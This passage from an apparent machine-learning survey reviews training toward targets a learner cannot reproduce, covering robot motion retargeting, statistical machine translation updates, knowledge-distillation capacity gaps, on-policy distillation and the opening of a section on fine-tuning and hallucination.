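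Removing impossible motions probably accounts for only part of this gain. The filters also remove jittery clips, in which the software often misread the video. Removing only those clips raised success on the held-out motions to 83.0%, and removing only the clips with poor balance raised it to 81.3%. The two filters must overlap a good deal, so these results do not show how much of the harm came from motions the robot cannot perform and how much from noise.

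Lee and colleagues also prepared the same clean recordings with four retargeting methods. Success ranged from 52.8% to 79.5%, with their own method first and GMR third at 61.7%. GMR, developed by Araújo and colleagues, had been the best public method in that group's tests. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) reports better training with its own references than with either group's. Each group ranks its own method above its public rivals, so the rankings are less convincing than the shared finding that the choice of references affects results.

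### Repairing a reference instead of discarding it

Li and colleagues use a policy with full information to follow each flawed reference as closely as it can in a simulator, and they record the robot's actual motion, which necessarily respects the robot's physics. They then train a second policy, which has only the robot's own sensors, on these recordings. They argue that the second policy needs corrected references because it cannot identify impossible ones without the robot's exact position and speed. The correction moved joints by about 2 cm on average and removed all the floating and sinking.

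They compared training on raw and repaired references, and scored both policies by how closely they followed the raw motion.

| Training clips | Success, raw | Success, repaired | Average joint error, raw | Average joint error, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.1% | 40.9 mm | 38.2 mm |
| 20 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 48.0 mm | 42.9 mm |
| 40 | 88.2% | 92.6% | 51.0 mm | 44.6 mm |

The policies trained on repaired references followed the raw motion more closely than the policies trained on the raw motion itself. But the first group also received repaired references as commands during the test, so some of the benefit may come from easier commands rather than better training.

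*ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reference while the policy is still learning to follow it. Each round of training shifts the reference a little toward what the robot managed to do. The researchers have used this method to fit human motion to a four-legged robot. They limit how far the reference can move, since it could otherwise drift toward whatever the robot already does.

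Repair is harder when a person steers the robot live, because the faults appear as the robot moves. Li and colleagues run their repair step in real time. In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy on about 3.5 hours of motion to withstand faulty references.

### Copying actions, states or outcomes

Giving the robot the same joint angles as a person is the simplest way to copy the person's actions, but it puts the robot's hands and feet in the wrong places if its proportions are different. The methods above mostly copy states, meaning where the main parts of the body should be at each moment, and leave the policy to find the motor commands. This discards the person's exact joint angles and the forces involved, but keeps the path and the timing. Copying states still fails if the robot cannot reach them, as happened to Price and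 Boutilier's learner.

Copying only the outcome of a demonstration discards its path and timing, so a robot that cannot dunk could score with a layup. Christiano's slow robot could likewise stack the blocks at its own speed.

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with four levels, from copying a motion to copying its purpose. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, such as making tea with a tea bag, then attempts the task in its own scene. The more that scene differs from the video, the less of the demonstration the robot can copy exactly.

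| Level | The robot's scene | What it can still copy | Tea example | Average success | XSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects and layout | The motion | Steep the tea bag | 42% | 53% |
| L1 | Same objects, moved | The final state of each object | Reach for the tea bag in its new place | 42% | 57% |
| L2 | Different objects of the same kind | The task | Use loose tea leaves | 39% | 56% |
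| L3 | Objects of another kind | The purpose | Mix matcha powder | 29% | 29% |

Human judges determined the success rates by watching a real two-armed robot attempt five tasks. The average covers four models, each trained on paired recordings of humans and robots doing other tasks, and then on ten demonstrations of each new task. XSkill, which learns a representation of skills shared by humans and robots, was the best of the four until L3.

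Zhou and colleagues conclude that using a different kind of object for the same purpose is the decisive barrier. The evidence is strongest for XSkill, which accounts for about two thirds of the average drop between L2 and L3. The other models had lower scores to begin with, and one scored 33% at both levels. Without demonstrations of the new tasks, none of the models tested in simulation succeeded more than 13% of the time.

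Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark changes the scene but keeps the difference between the human's body and the robot's roughly constant. It therefore does not measure how robots cope with a more capable demonstrator. Its results are still relevant because a robot that cannot copy a motion has to work out the motion's purpose, and current models are not good at this.

Copying the outcome is enough when only the result matters and the robot has some way to achieve it. If the goal is a full cup, it makes no difference whether the water comes from a teapot or a tap. Copying the outcome is not enough for a dance, where the motion is the point, or for passing someone a knife, where some ways of doing it are much safer than others. It also gives the robot less guidance on how to reach the result. Someone also has to decide what counts as the same outcome, because a video of a person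 making tea does not show whether that person would have accepted matcha.

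## What did machine translation learn from references its systems could not produce?

Translation systems of the 2000s learned from human translations, many of which they could not produce. The usual design was phrase-based translation, as described in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003). The system splits the foreign sentence into short runs of words, looks up an English version of each in a phrase table, and puts the English phrases in order. Software builds the table from sentences paired with their translations, after estimating which words in each pair correspond. A derivation is one complete choice of split, phrases and order. Several derivations can give the same English sentence, and the training data contains only the sentences, so the derivation is hidden.

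The phrase table and the limits on reordering determine which sentences the system can build, and its weights only rank those sentences. If a reference translation is not among them, no setting of the weights will produce it. This happens when the reference contains a word missing from the table, when the translator rephrased freely, or when a phrase moved farther than the system allows. Errors in matching words between the two languages can also keep a needed phrase pair out of the table.

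Engineers put more references out of reach by limiting how many translations a system considered for each phrase. Auli, Lopez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systematic Analysis of Translation Model Search Spaces*, found 288 translations of the French word *problème* in one phrase table. Systems typically considered only the 20 most likely, which excluded "challenge" (25th), "obstacle" (44th) and "dilemma" (105th). Removing the limit nearly tripled the share of references that the system could reproduce exactly. This test is strict, since one missing comma counts as a failure, but a system can also pass it by using wrong translations. Of 20 references that became reproducible when the limit rose from 20 to 50, nine relied on sound translations and the rest relied on errors in the table, such as French *la* ("the") translated as "their".

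### Bold, local and hybrid updating

In 2006, Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, in *An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation*, compared three ways of choosing a training target. They used the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects the weights after each wrong prediction:

$$w \leftarrow w + \Phi(x,y_t,h_t) - \Phi(x,y_p,h_p).$$

Here $x$ is the French sentence, $y$ an English sentence and $h$ its derivation. The subscript $t$ marks the target and $p$ the system's prediction. $\Phi$ lists the features of a translation, such as the phrase pairs it uses, and the system scores a translation by $w\cdot\Phi$, where $w$ holds the feature weights. The update raises the weights of features found only in the target and lowers those of features found only in the prediction. The update needs a derivation of the target, so the perceptron cannot train toward a reference that the system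 cannot build.

Bold updating trains the system towards the reference, using the highest-scoring derivation that produces it, and skips the sentence if no derivation does. Local updating uses the translation with the highest BLEU score from the system's own list of best translations as the target. BLEU measures how many of a translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Hybrid updating uses bold updating when the system can produce the reference and local updating when it cannot.

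Liang and colleagues illustrate the danger of bold updating with the French *voté sur demande d'urgence*. The reference is "vote on a request for urgent procedure", and the system predicts "vote on emergency request". Local updating moves the system toward "vote on an urgent request", which uses sensible phrase pairs. Bold updating moves it toward the reference, but through a derivation that translates the apostrophe in *d'urgence* as "a". The update rewards this pairing, and the algorithm cannot detect the error because the training data does not include the correct derivation.

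The experiment used 5,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, each 5 to 15 words long. One version of the decoder, the program that searches for the best translation, kept the phrases in their French order, while the other could swap neighbouring phrases. The table gives BLEU scores on 1,000 other sentences.

| Decoder | References it could build | Bold | Local | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
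| Fixed order | 1,296 of 5,000 | 34.3 | 34.6 | 34.5 |
| Swaps allowed | 1,601 of 5,000 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 33.6 |

These scores do not measure the harm of training toward references the system cannot build, because bold updating skips those references. Bold updating may have done worse because it used less than a third of the data, or because it learned from bad derivations. The hybrid results help to separate these explanations. With swaps allowed, local and hybrid updating both used all 5,000 sentences and followed the same rule on 3,399 of them. They differed only on the 1,601 sentences whose references the system could build, and training toward the exact reference on those sentences lowered hybrid updating's score by 1.1 points. Adding the other 3,399 sentences to bold updating raised its score by only 0.1. With the order fixed, the three methods' scores are too close to support much of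 a conclusion.

With swaps allowed, the system could build 305 more references, but the score for bold updating fell by 0.8. Liang and colleagues explain that the extra freedom also allows stranger derivations. Bold updating scored about 80 on its training data, compared with 40 for local updating, but this advantage did not carry over to new sentences.

### Hope and fear

In *Online Learning Methods For Discriminative Training of Phrase Based Statistical Machine Translation* (2007), Arun and Koehn tested a different aggressive target on Czech–English translation. Before training, they searched the translations the system could build for each sentence and chose the one with the highest BLEU score as the target. This gave every sentence a target the system could produce, even when it could not produce the reference. They compared this "max-BLEU" target with local updating, using both the perceptron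 and MIRA, a related algorithm that changes the weights only as much as needed to score the target far enough above the prediction.

| Algorithm | Local target | Max-BLEU target |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 27.4 | 25.2 |
| MIRA | 27.5 | 24.6 |

The max-BLEU targets were closer to the references but produced worse systems. Length explains part of the difference. The targets were short, and the systems trained on them wrote translations only 88–89% as long as the references, compared with 91% for local updating. Undoing BLEU's length penalty reduces the gap from 2.2 points to about 1.3 for the perceptron, and from 2.8 to about 2.3 for MIRA. Arun and Koehn also tried scaling each update by its target's BLEU score, so that targets closer to the reference counted for more. This improved local updating but made both max-BLEU systems worse.

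*Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models* (Chiang, 2012) gives an example of how a system can build a good translation from incorrect phrase translations. An Arabic sentence means, word for word, "A piece of a salted biscuit, a 'pretzel,' blocked his throat." The reference translation is "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat." A system could produce this exactly if its translation table wrongly paired the Arabic for "blocked piece of" with "a pretzel" and the Arabic for "pretzel" with "became lodged in". Training toward that derivation would strengthen both errors, so the literal translation is a better target even though it is further from the reference.

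Local updating tends to avoid such derivations because its list contains only translations that the model already scores highly. But as the list grows, local updating approaches max-BLEU updating, and Chiang notes that the best length is unclear. Chiang, Marton and Resnik had therefore proposed choosing the translation with the highest sum of BLEU and model score, in *Online Large-Margin Training of Syntactic and Structural Translation Features* (2008). They warned that max-BLEU targets are so far from the translations the model scores highly that the targets cause "violent updates".

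Chiang calls this target the hope derivation and pairs it with a fear derivation, which training pushes the model away from. If $s(d)$ is the model's score for derivation $d$ and $\ell(d)$ is its loss, meaning how much worse than the reference it is by BLEU, then

$$d_{\text{hope}}=\arg\max_d\,[\,s(d)-\ell(d)\,],\qquad d_{\text{fear}}=\arg\max_d\,[\,s(d)+\ell(d)\,].$$

The fear derivation is a bad translation that the model scores highly. Suppose the system has three candidates:

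| Candidate | Model score | Loss | Score − loss | Score + loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, built from bad phrase pairs | −14 | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| Literal translation | −4 | 3 | −7 | −1 |
| Garbled translation | −3 | 9 | −12 | 6 |

Training moves the model from the garbled translation toward the literal one. If the loss counted five times as much in choosing the hope derivation, the reference would score −14 and the literal translation −19, so the reference would be chosen and training would reinforce the bad phrase pairs. Hope derivations are thus an early example of changing the training target to one the learner can reach.

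On Arabic–English translation, Chiang found that giving the loss more weight made the system improve faster at first but finish lower. The smallest weight he tried was an exception, perhaps because it needed more training. This is the most direct evidence that the compromise helps, and his overall results are weaker evidence. With the same 13 features, hope-and-fear training scored 44.9, and minimum error rate training (MERT), then the standard method, scored 45.2. Hope-and-fear training reached 47.6 after he improved the algorithm and added over ten thousand features for individual words, far more than MERT can handle reliably.

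### Was the reference to blame?

In *Max-Violation Perceptron and Forced Decoding for Scalable MT Training*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2013) argued that bold updating had failed because of search errors, not unreasonable derivations. A decoder builds its translation step by step and keeps only a limited number of partial translations, called the beam, so it may discard one that would have led to the reference.

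Suppose that after three foreign words, the best partial derivation of the reference scores −9, and the decoder discards it because the beam is full of partial translations that score between −7 and −5. The finished reference would have scored −15, but the decoder returns a translation that scores −17. The weights already rank the finished reference higher, so there is no error to correct at the end of the sentence. Bold updating changes the weights anyway, which widens the gap between the two scores and may not stop the decoder from discarding the reference early.

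Yu and colleagues call such an update invalid because the perceptron's convergence proof assumes that each update corrects an error. In their system, more than half of the bold updates were invalid even when the beam held 30 partial translations.

Their method still trains toward the exact reference. It first finds all the derivations that produce the reference, a step called forced decoding. At each stage of the search, it compares the best partial derivation of the reference with the best competitor in the beam, then updates the model at the stage where the competitor leads by the most. In the example, the update would come after three words, where the lead is 4.

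On a small Chinese–English dataset, this "max-violation" method clearly outperformed both bold and local updating. Local updating did better than bold updating, which got worse as training continued, but both scored below MERT. Bold and max-violation updating both train toward exact references but differ in where they make the correction, so the gap between their results is strong evidence that the exact reference was not in itself a harmful target.

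| Training data | References the system could build | Share of words in them | Test gain over MERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, 30,000 pairs | 21.4% | 8.8% | 2.0 |
| Chinese–English, 230,000 pairs | 32.1% | 12.7% | 2.0 |
| Spanish–English, 174,000 pairs | 55.0% | 43.9% | 1.1 |

Short sentences are easier to build, so the references the system could build contained few of the words in the data, especially in Chinese, whose word order differs more from English. Yu and colleagues recovered some of the lost data by also training on the opening of a sentence when the system could build that but not the whole sentence. This raised the share of words used to 24.6% on the small Chinese dataset and 32.8% on the large one.

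The gains over MERT also depended on millions of extra features. On the small dataset's development set, max-violation training scored 25.8 with all its features but 22.3 with only the 11 that MERT used. MERT scored about 23.6.

These results overturn the general advice to avoid exact references, but they do not show that Liang and colleagues misdiagnosed their own system. Yu and colleagues counted invalid updates in a different system, which translated other languages and longer sentences. The score of 80 on Liang and colleagues' training data suggests that their decoder often found something close to the reference during training, so bad derivations may have contributed too. Exact references can be good targets when training accounts for search errors, but Yu and colleagues did not try max-violation updates with hope derivations or other nearby targets, which may be better.

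None of these methods trained directly toward a complete reference that the system could not build. Bold updating skipped such references, local and hybrid updating used them only to choose a target from the system's own list, and Yu and colleagues used at most their openings. They saw an advantage in selecting buildable references, because these tend to be more literal and of higher quality. The work in this dispute therefore did not directly measure what happens when a learner trains toward targets it cannot produce.

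### Later uses of reachable references

Neural translation systems no longer use a phrase table and can give some probability to any sentence. But in simultaneous translation, the system starts before the speaker has finished, so a reference can still depend on words the system has not yet received. A "wait-$k$" system waits for $k$ words and then outputs one word for each new word it receives.

*Improving Simultaneous Translation with Pseudo References* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a Chinese sentence whose words come in the order "Clinton's last stop is Ukraine". The human reference is "Ukraine will be Clinton's last stop". A system with $k=1$ would have to learn to output "Ukraine" after receiving only "Clinton". The human translator had read the whole sentence, so the reference relies on privileged information.

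To create easier references, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary translation model on whole sentences, then ran it on the training data, revealing the source words gradually. For the Clinton sentence, this gave "Clinton's last stop is Ukraine". They kept the 40% of these pseudo-references with the highest BLEU scores against the human references and added them to the original training data.

| BLEU score | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=9$ |
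|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references only | 29.7 | 32.1 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| With selected pseudo-references | 32.3 | 34.3 | 36.4 | 38.4 | 38.8 |

The pseudo-references did the most to reduce the need for guessing when $k$ was small. If that were the only reason they helped, the gain should have been largest at $k=1$, but it was slightly larger at $k=7$ than at $k=1$. They also made the training set 40% larger, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

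Speech recognition researchers used a close relative of local updating. In Baskar, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *O-1*, the recogniser lists several possible transcripts of a recording, and training compares the one with the fewest word errors, $y_{\text{best}}$, with the one the model considers most probable, $y_{\text{top}}$. The loss is

$$-(1-E_{\text{best}})\log p(y_{\text{best}})+E_{\text{top}}\log p(y_{\text{top}}),$$

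where $E$ is a transcript's word error rate. Minimising it raises the probability of the best transcript on the list and lowers that of the top one, in proportion to its errors. Baskar and colleagues also kept the ordinary loss on the correct transcript, at a weight of 0.1.

With a 600-million-parameter model, the average word error rate over eight test sets fell from 11.4% to 9.3%. An older method that reduces the expected errors across the whole list reached 10.4%, though it trained with shorter lists. Unlike the phrase-based systems, this recogniser could already represent the correct transcript. Baskar and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the model's own best transcripts and to a loss that reflects word errors, which they also used to evaluate the recogniser.

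## What happens when a small model copies a stronger one?

Small language models are cheap to run, so developers often train a small model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. Beyond some point, a better teacher can produce a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, a name that implies the student is too small to copy what the teacher does.

Cho and Hariharan reported the effect in image classifiers in 2019 and found that stopping the teacher's training early reduced it. In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed the teacher assistant, a model of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. But Stanton and colleagues' student failed to match a teacher with the same architecture, which points to poor optimisation rather than lack of capacity. With language models, a third possible cause is that the teacher writes in a style to which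 the student assigns very low probability, even though the student has the capacity to learn it.

Teachers with the same architecture as the student help separate these explanations. If copying such a teacher still goes wrong, the cause must be something other than capacity.

### How large is the effect?

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. As the teachers improved, the students at first improved too and then got worse, while the KL divergence between teacher and student kept rising. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, $L_T$, which is its cross-entropy on real text. The student's loss followed

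$$L_S = L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde L_S$ the loss it would reach on ordinary text without a teacher. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The second term measures how badly the student mimics the teacher. As the teacher improves, the first term falls and the second rises, so the best teacher is the one at which they balance.

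The formula predicts losses to within about 1%, but it doesn't explain the capacity gap, because Busbridge and colleagues chose its form partly to reproduce the gap. It also combines the student's size and training data in a single term, so they describe the gap as one in "learning capacity", which includes both how well a model can optimise and which policies it can represent. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had earlier tied the best teacher's size to the student's size alone, a relationship that Busbridge and colleagues treat as a special case.

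In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with each of 24 teachers. The student trained on a mixture of real text and the teacher's probabilities, in whichever proportion worked best. The table shows the teachers trained on the most tokens, 300 billion. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The gains are relative to the same student trained without a teacher.

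| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's perplexity | Student's perplexity gain | Student's benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 12.5 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 8.3 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The student did better with the strongest teacher than with none, but better still with a weaker one. On benchmarks, the best teacher was the one with the student's own architecture, as we would expect if the student lacked the capacity to copy a stronger one. On perplexity, which is closer to what the training loss measures, the student did better with a teacher more than twice its size. The differences in results among the three larger teachers were small.

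A more direct test changes the student's capacity. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept the student's main network at about 0.4 billion parameters but changed how it computes. A looped student runs the same layers several times for each token. A recurrent student feeds its final internal state for one token into its computation for the next. The teachers had between 0.8 and 3.9 billion parameters. Scores are in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

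| Student | No teacher | Best teacher | Largest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| Looped three times | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
| Looped four times | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| Recurrent | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrence gives the student the capacity to use a stronger teacher. If capacity were the whole explanation, the student looped four times should also have been able to use one, because it outperformed the recurrent student with or without a teacher. But it did slightly worse with the largest teacher than with a smaller one. Recurrence also changes the training procedure, so it may have made optimisation easier. The reversals are only 0.001 or 0.002 bits, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown them to be statistically significant.

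### How a better teacher can do harm

Busbridge and colleagues also give a mathematical example with perfect optimisation and unlimited data, so that only capacity matters. Teacher and student both approximate a function with a weighted sum of building blocks. A larger model can use more blocks, but each model also has a limit on the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Suppose the true function uses 100 blocks, each with a weight of 1. The student can use only the first 25, and both models have a budget of 5.

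| Blocks the teacher can use | Weight on each block | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 8.66 | 8.66 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 7.37 | 8.78 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.00 | 9.01 |

With 25 blocks, the teacher can use the correct weight for each one. With 100, it has to halve all the weights to stay within its limit. The teacher is more accurate overall with 100 blocks, but the student can copy only the first 25 weights, which are now half what they should be.

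The harm depends on the teacher having a budget. Without a budget, the teacher would keep the first 25 weights at 1 however many blocks it added, and the student would lose nothing by copying it. It is unclear whether large language models make a similar tradeoff, but Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks trained on a puzzle with easy and hard cases. A student of intermediate size got worse when its teacher became too large or trained for too long.

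### Copying written reasoning

Developers often train small models on reasoning traces, the worked solutions of larger models. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared short traces with long ones, both from teachers with 32 billion parameters. They also compared traces from a 3-billion-parameter teacher with traces from a 72-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for five of the students, all from the Qwen2.5 family.

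| Student's parameters | Short traces | Long traces | 3-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The smaller students did better with short traces, and the two smallest did better with the weaker teacher. What a student already knows probably matters too, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size. Training also changed the students' style. The tokens whose ranking shifted most were mainly words like "wait" and "But".

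*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated these experiments and also tested the students before training. Most students scored lower after copying either teacher than they had before, so the experiments largely compared how much each teacher lowered the students' scores. The paper leaves the cause open, but scores fell less in training runs with fewer weight updates, which suggests that optimisation is at least partly responsible.

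They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students, and let each teacher supply all its correct solutions. Copying now helped on most tasks. Among those tasks, they looked for a capacity gap, where the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost its advantage as students grew. They found this pattern on eight of 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, but on only two of ten when the teachers differed in trace length. Each task had only about 100 test questions, and no consistent capacity gap appeared when the researchers repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds.

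When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's, mostly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. On two tasks the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many examples, and its advantage largely disappeared when both teachers' students trained on the same problems.

### Memorising noise to satisfy a confident teacher

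Training on a target the student cannot represent may also damage some of what the student has already learned. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) shows how this happens in image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier misread an image by changing it very slightly. Adversarial training defends against this by training the classifier on images altered to cause the largest error. Partway through training, accuracy on altered versions of new images often starts to fall, while accuracy on altered training images keeps rising. Adversarial distillation replaces the correct labels with the probabilities predicted by a teacher that already resists attacks. Some teachers prevent the decline, but others, including very robust ones, don't.

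Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each architecture on a standard set of 50,000 images and looked for images that all 60 misclassified. They found 8,979 for a small network and 1,559 for the largest. This suggests that the small network lacks capacity, though a network may also fail on an image because training didn't find the right weights.

The theory uses a two-layer network that sorts images into two classes. One patch of each image contains a feature that reveals the class, and the other patches are random noise. The student can detect this feature in most images, but a few images contain a different feature that the theory assumes the student cannot detect.

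The student first learns the visible feature. Its errors on most images then shrink, and those images stop changing its weights. The few remaining images still produce large errors because the student detects only noise in them. It can reduce these errors only by memorising each image's noise as a sign of its class. An attacker can then add a trace of that noise to a new image, and the student's response to the noise overwhelms its response to the real feature. Lee and Chung prove that under attack such a student does essentially no better than guessing, even on new images whose feature it has learned.

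The outcome depends on how confident the teacher is about the images the student can't interpret. Let $p$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class and $q$ the student's. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for that class is

$$q-p.$$

On one of these images, the student begins near $q=0.5$. If the teacher is confident, with $p=0.99$, the slope is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student until it has memorised enough noise to become confident too. If the teacher can't detect the feature either, $p$ is 0.5, the slope is zero, and the student can match the target without using the noise. Correct labels are equivalent to $p=1$, so ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way as training with a confident teacher.

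In a test on real images, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As this share rose, students of a confident teacher got worse under attack, while students of an uncertain teacher remained stable. Lee and Chung also compared two teachers using five distillation methods. Under a strong attack, students of the confident teacher classified 40.7% of images correctly, compared with 50.6% for students of the uncertain teacher. Without an attack the difference was less than one point, so the harm appeared mostly under attack. These two teachers differed in more than their confidence, so the test with replaced images is better evidence. These results don't show that language models memorise noise for the same reason.

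### Does on-policy distillation help?

On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text itself, has a clear advantage when the teacher makes random mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model such a teacher as

$$\pi_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu,$$

where $\pi^*$ is a perfect policy, $\nu$ is noise and $\eta$ is how often the noise takes over. If $\eta$ is 0.2 and every intrusion spoils the answer, only about one in a thousand 31-token answers is correct. Sriraman and colleagues prove that a student trained on recorded answers may need an amount of data that grows exponentially with their length. When the student writes the text, the teacher's errors don't accumulate in it. After a correct beginning, the teacher still recommends the right next token 80% of the time. With a suitable on-policy method, the data needed grows only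 polynomially.

One experiment trained a student model to add 31 numbers, using a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time and produced only noise once an answer contained an error. With standard on-policy distillation, the student learned nothing, even after more than a million queries. With the paper's own version, in which the student always writes its most probable token, it reached perfect accuracy. In the standard method the student samples its tokens, so it probably made errors, after which the teacher's output was useless.

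The theory assumes the student can represent the perfect policy, so it explains a benefit for noisy teachers but not for teachers that are too capable. Sriraman and colleagues also trained a 270-million-parameter student to copy a 1-billion-parameter teacher on school mathematics. With the teacher's normal output, every on-policy method clearly beat training on recorded answers. The comparison doesn't show whether the student's limited capacity contributed to this result.

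On-policy distillation can also make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning. When they trained it to copy its version from before reinforcement learning, it lost everything it had gained, as one would expect. They then used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family as that earlier version. This teacher scored slightly higher than the student, but the student still fell to the same level, along almost the same path.

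Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that students learn a teacher's reasoning patterns rather than its score, and that the two teachers provided nearly the same training signal on the student's text. Limited capacity could also contribute, if a small model that reasons like the larger teacher can perform no better than the earlier version.

Their other experiments are stronger evidence that style matters. Two teachers with 4 billion parameters had similar scores, but the student learned more from the one whose likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. Teacher size can't explain that difference. Some students that had failed to learn from a teacher succeeded after being briefly trained in the ordinary way on that teacher's answers, so they evidently had the capacity to learn from it.

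Teachers that had received extra reinforcement learning also produced better students than teachers trained the same way as the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues attribute this to those teachers' new abilities. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found the same advantage when training used only questions that both teachers answered correctly, or only questions that both got wrong, so the better teacher's knowledge of the answers can't explain it.

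In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, a student with 1.7 billion parameters was more accurate after copying a teacher of its own size than after copying a stronger one with 4 billion. Either the student's limited capacity or the stronger teacher's unfamiliar style could explain this result. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proves that on-policy distillation with the forward KL can lower a student's reward even when its teacher is stronger.

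### When the student writes what the teacher never would

On-policy distillation depends on the teacher giving good feedback on text it didn't write. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having the teacher finish two partial answers to each question, one begun by the student and one by the teacher. A separate model scored the reasoning in both. As training went on, the teacher increasingly scored lower when continuing the student's text than when continuing its own. By the end, the gap was more than 0.1 on about 24% of questions.

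Part of that difference may come from mistakes in the student's text, which would make any continuation harder. But the problem can also get worse over successive rounds. If the student starts repeating phrases and the teacher's advice doesn't discourage it strongly enough, the student will write more repetitive text in the next round and again receive poor advice.

Chen, Qi and colleagues therefore change who writes the training text. They draw each token from a blend of the two models, in proportion to

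$$\pi_{\text{student}}^{\,1-\eta}\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,\eta},$$

where $\eta$ now sets the teacher's influence. If the student gives a repeated phrase a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 1%, an equal blend of the two gives it 23%. Running both models at every token would be slow, so they train a third model to approximate the blend. The student still learns from the teacher's probabilities, but on text the teacher is more likely to understand. (Other methods choose whole traces that the student itself could plausibly have written.)

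The teacher had 4 billion parameters. On eight mathematics benchmarks, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 17.5% with this method, compared with 16.1% for standard on-policy distillation. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 35.4% instead of 28.5%, and its answers were 41% shorter. The student that was the same size as its teacher gained more, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to have limited its score under standard distillation.

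## Does training on unknown facts teach a model to make things up?

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on example answers from people or stronger models. These answers can contain facts that the model has not learned. Many researchers suspect that training on such facts teaches a model to make things up, or "hallucinate".

One dataset pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County". Google's PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, so the writer knew the fact and the model did not. The training loss falls as the model gives "Hubbard County" more probability, while "I don't know" earns no credit, although it would have been the honest reply. The argument is that after many such examples, the model will give precise answers whether or not it knows them.

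The conclusion is the weak step, because a large model can memorise that Benedict is in Hubbard County, and then it knows the fact. It cannot learn the writer's rule, "say where the place is", from the example, because following that rule for other places takes facts that the example does not contain. The model might instead learn "always name a place", or it might learn "name the place if you know it" and memorise the training answers. If every training example ends in an answer, both rules fit the data, so only experiments can show which one models learn.

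### Why a calibrated imitator still sounds certain

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. A calibrated imitator is not necessarily safe, because the user sees only one answer even when the imitator spreads its probability over all the answers it cannot choose between.

Suppose 95% of writers asked for someone's birthday give it correctly and 5% reply that they don't know. A model with no information about the person minimises its loss by matching the average distribution of replies across people it can't tell apart. It therefore replies "I don't know" 5% of the time and otherwise picks a date at random. About 94.7% of its replies are wrong dates, written as if the writer knew the birthday.

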